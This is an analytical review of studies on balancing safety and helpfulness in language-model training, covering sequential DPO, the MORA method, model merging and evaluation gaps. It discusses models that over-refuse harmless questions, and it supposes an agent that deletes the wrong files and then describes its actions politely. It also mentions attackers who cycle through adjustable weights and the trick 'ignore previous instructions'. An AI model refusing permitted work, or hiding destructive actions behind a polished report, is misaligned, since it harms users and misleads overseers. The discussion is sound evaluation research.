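Developers often train a model for one goal after another, and later training can undo the effects of earlier training. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, a study from May 2026, measures this effect with DPO on a Llama-3 model that had previously received only supervised fine-tuning. The harmless rate is the share of answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 classifies as safe. The helpfulness win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers on ordinary AlpacaEval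 instructions, with the starting model at 50%.

| Training with DPO | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 75.1% | 62.4% |

Safety training raised the harmless rate by 44 points, and helpfulness training afterwards lowered it by 34. The helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and rated answers that was not designed to teach harm. When the researchers used HelpSteer2 instead, helpfulness training alone lowered the harmless rate to 30.0%, with a win rate of 68.3%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will stay safe just because the new training data look harmless.

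Training for safety last preserved more safety, but the harmless rate was still 15 points below that of the model trained only for safety. Safety training also reduces helpfulness somewhat whether it comes first or last, so changing the order alters the trade-off without removing it.

The study also trains for both goals at once, using safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness data from UltraFeedback:

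| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Rewarded soup | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MOD | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA (multi-objective reward assimilation) is the study's own method. The soup and MOD were both safer than random routing between the safety and helpfulness specialists at the same win rate. Routing that matched the soup's win rate would send 24% of prompts to the safety specialist and give a harmless rate of about 51%. The soup's harmless rate was 9 points higher than that, and MOD's was 18 points higher than that of routing matched to its own win rate. Both methods still gave harmful answers to about a third or more of the AdvBench requests.

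The gap between these methods and the last three in the table may come mainly from the training data. RSDPO-W, MO-ODPO and MORA all sample several answers from a model and use automatic scores to choose the better and worse ones for training. In another experiment, the researchers did the same with ordinary DPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring safe answer with a worse one that was unsafe where possible. After training on safety and HelpSteer2 prompts together, the model's harmless rate was 99.5% and its win rate was 54.4%. A simple method can therefore be very safe by this measure if its training pairs clearly contrast safe and unsafe answers.

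The comparison also gives only one setting for each method, such as equal weights for MODPO. A soup with more weight on safety would probably have had a higher harmless rate and a lower win rate, so one point per method doesn't show which method has the best front. The results for all the competing methods come from the MORA paper's own runs. MORA's lead over MO-ODPO in harmlessness is 8 of 520 requests, which could be chance, but its 10-point lead in helpfulness is more substantial.

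The researchers also used Llama Guard 3 both to determine which answers counted as safe in MORA's training data and to evaluate the trained models. The models could therefore have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard 3 rates as safe, even when it is wrong. A different classifier or human judges would provide a better test.

### Do single-purpose prompts cause the conflict?

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* argues that safety and helpfulness conflict because most training prompts involve only one of them. A purely harmful request gives the model nothing legitimate to help with, so the model learns to refuse in a few words. The researchers sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt. On safety prompts, more than 30% of the answers got the lowest of five helpfulness grades, and taking more samples did not improve the distribution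 of grades. They conclude that the prompt limits what the model can achieve.

The sampling experiment is weak evidence for this. Drawing more answers from the same model improves the best answer on average, but it shouldn't change the share of answers that get each grade. A different model might also produce better answers to the same prompts. The grading instructions also create part of the conflict, because they tell the judge not to lower the helpfulness grade for illegal or dangerous content. When a prompt asks for dangerous instructions, a full answer therefore gets a high helpfulness grade and a refusal gets a low one, regardless of the training data.

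The argument is more convincing as advice about training data. MORA creates prompts in which a model can be both safe and helpful:

1. Sample answers to safety prompts and keep the prompts whose answers have an average helpfulness grade below 3.5.
2. Pair each one with an unrelated harmless request. Ask a language model to write four natural messages that contain both requests.
3. Let the model being trained answer each message eight times. Label the answers as safe or unsafe with Llama Guard 3 and score them with a separate reward model.
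4. Discard messages whose eight answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, choose the message with the largest difference in reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe answer.
5. Train with DPO to prefer that safe answer to that unsafe one.

In one example, a user's message asks how to get a legally parked car towed and also asks about a technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. The best answer declines the first request and explains the technique. Refusing the whole message is also safe, but the reward model should score it lower because it ignores the legitimate question. The training therefore teaches the model to refuse only the unsafe part of a message.

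The researchers made 5,856 such examples and used them in place of the purely harmful prompts. Training first for safety and then for helpfulness gave MORA a harmless rate of 99.3% and a win rate of 73.2%. The reverse order gave 99.8% and 64.4%. The harmless rate was high in both orders, but the win rate was almost 9 points lower when safety came last, so the new prompts did not remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness.

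Neither benchmark tests the skill MORA teaches, because AdvBench contains only harmful requests and AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions. A more direct test would use new messages that mix the two and score each part of the answer separately. MORA also produces a single model with a fixed balance, so its results don't show whether the model would stay safe if a user could change the objective weights.

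### Merging in a model without safety training

Averaging parameters can weaken safety even if nobody trains the model on anything new. Write each specialist's parameters as the starting parameters $\theta_0$ plus a change $\Delta_i$. A soup is then

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta_i$$

If only the safety specialist has had safety training, the soup contains the fraction $\lambda_{\mathrm{safety}}$ of the parameter change from that training. If all the specialists start from a model that is already safe, the change from safety training is part of $\theta_0$, and averaging does not shrink it. Each specialist's later training can still damage safety, as the DPO results show.

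An experiment with openly available models suggests how quickly dilution could matter. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. Their goal was better calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They also tested the merged models on ToxiGen, this time with a score where higher is safer:

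| Mixing coefficient of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Mixing in 10% of the base model removed about two thirds of Gemma's improvement from instruction tuning and all of Qwen's. A developer who looked only at Gemma's scores for following instructions and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, would have considered the merge a success. With the main merging method and the same coefficient of 0.9, the instruction-following score fell only from 77.1% to 76.2%, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 39.8% to 41.4%.

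The merged models' lower ToxiGen score may mean that they became worse at classifying hateful statements, not that they became more willing to write them. Hu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of toxic generation, but they ran it with the LM Evaluation Harness, where the ToxiGen task is to classify statements as hateful or not. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a base model and at coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which could happen if it gave the same answer to nearly every question.

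A second benchmark, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge, and lower scores are safer. Gemma scored 56.4 after instruction tuning, and its merged models scored between 57.2 and 58.8. Qwen's score rose from 58.4 to at most 62.5. These differences are small, and the test measures what a model knows, not whether it would share that knowledge with someone planning harm.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model adds no new risk because the base model is already public and is at least as unsafe. The second claim isn't fully supported, since all nine of their Qwen merges scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. The argument also applies only to what a malicious person could obtain, not to the risk for ordinary users whose safety-trained assistant is replaced by a weaker merge. A developer can't restore safety simply by raising the coefficient above 1, because high values can damage the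 model's ability to follow instructions. In one test, the instruction-following score fell from 75.4% at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0.

More elaborate merging methods can preserve more safety than plain averaging. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that merging generally balanced the three better. The paper's own merging method, RESM, improved on data mixing by 2–5% and on earlier merging methods by 1–3%.

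RESM builds on TSV-M, which breaks each specialist's change to a layer into simple components, keeps the largest and adjusts them to reduce interference between specialists. RESM also chooses how many components to keep in each layer and gives each specialist a share of the layer based on its unusually large parameter changes. If these changes add up to 1 for harmlessness, 2 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, the harmlessness specialist gets a share of one sixth. The balance therefore depends on how training changed the parameters, so a developer who wants safety to count for more has to add that priority separately.

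The MORA study's comparison makes the advantage of merging look less general. Its soup was 4 points more harmless than DPO on mixed data but 4 points less helpful, so their averages were almost the same. The study also combined harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness on Llama-3, using UltraFeedback for the last two:

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
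|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one goal after another | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Rewarded soup | 56.2% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| TSV-M | 68.7% | 66.8% | 63.5% |
| KnOTS | 82.3% | 63.7% | 61.8% |
| OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| MORA | 99.7% | 76.6% | 72.5% |

KnOTS, another merging method, aligns the specialists' changes before combining them. It scored 26 points higher on harmlessness than the plain soup and somewhat higher on helpfulness. OrthAlign, which is not a merging method, restricts training for each goal to directions that should not disturb the others, and it kept more of all three qualities than KnOTS did. A poor result from a plain soup therefore doesn't show that separately trained goals are incompatible. But all these figures come from one team's runs, which used the same classifier to measure safety.

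### When a higher harmless rate means more refusals

A model that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 100% on AdvBench, the same as a model that accurately recognized harmful requests and refused only those. Helpfulness scores on ordinary instructions reveal only the more extreme cases of excessive refusal, because a model may answer questions about cooking and still refuse a harmless question about medicines or computer security.

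The MORA study shows signs of this problem. When the researchers trained for the two goals in sequence on sampled pairs, the harmless rate was at least 97.5%, but the win rate was only 34% to 46%, below that of the starting model. They attribute such losses to short, standard refusals. The win rate alone can't confirm this, since a model can also lose by giving vague or incomplete answers, but counting refusals separately would.

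Some models refused most prompts in tests by Karmakar and colleagues, and some refused harmless questions about yogurt in tests by Lee and colleagues. For these models, a rise in the harmless rate would have exaggerated the improvement.

A sweep of the safety weight needs to include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar at every setting. Suppose raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces harmful answers from 10% to 5% but increases refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 40%. The model has become more cautious with both kinds of request, and its ability to tell them apart may not have improved. Measuring refusals of harmless requests is more important when brevity is also an objective, because a short refusal can score well on both safety and brevity.

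### Failures that these tests can miss

MORA's harmless rate of 96.5% on AdvBench means that 18 of 520 answers were harmful, but it doesn't measure how severe they were. The kind of harm could also change with the weights. A new setting could remove many mildly harmful answers and add a few severely harmful ones, and the harmless rate would still rise. Reporting results by type and severity of harm at each setting would reveal such changes.

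People who want harmful answers also adapt their requests. AdvBench's basic requests state their purpose openly, so they are easy to recognize. MORA's training messages hide a harmful request among ordinary text, but the instructions for writing them exclude common tricks such as role-play, fictional scenarios and orders to ignore previous instructions. A high harmless rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to these tricks.

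Adjustable weights give an attacker something else to vary. If a model had 66 settings and failed independently on 1% of harmful requests at each one, an attacker who tried them all would get a harmful answer to about 48% of those requests. The same difficult requests would probably cause failures at many settings, so the real figure would be lower. The average failure rate over settings would still be 1%, which would hide the added risk. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that succeed on at least one setting a user can reach.

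The tests above score one answer at a time with fixed weights, so they also don't show how a model behaves when the weights change during a conversation. A user of an adjustable model could start with a high safety weight, lower it after several turns and ask the model to continue. The next answer would then come from a different policy than the earlier text.

Agents, which use tools and act over many steps, may cause harm through their actions rather than their text. An agent could delete the wrong files and then describe what it did in polite, non-toxic language. A brevity reward might discourage it from explaining a risk or asking for confirmation before acting, but a test of single answers would show only that its messages were shorter. Testing an agent at different objective weights means checking what it did, what it had permission to do and whether it stopped when it should have.
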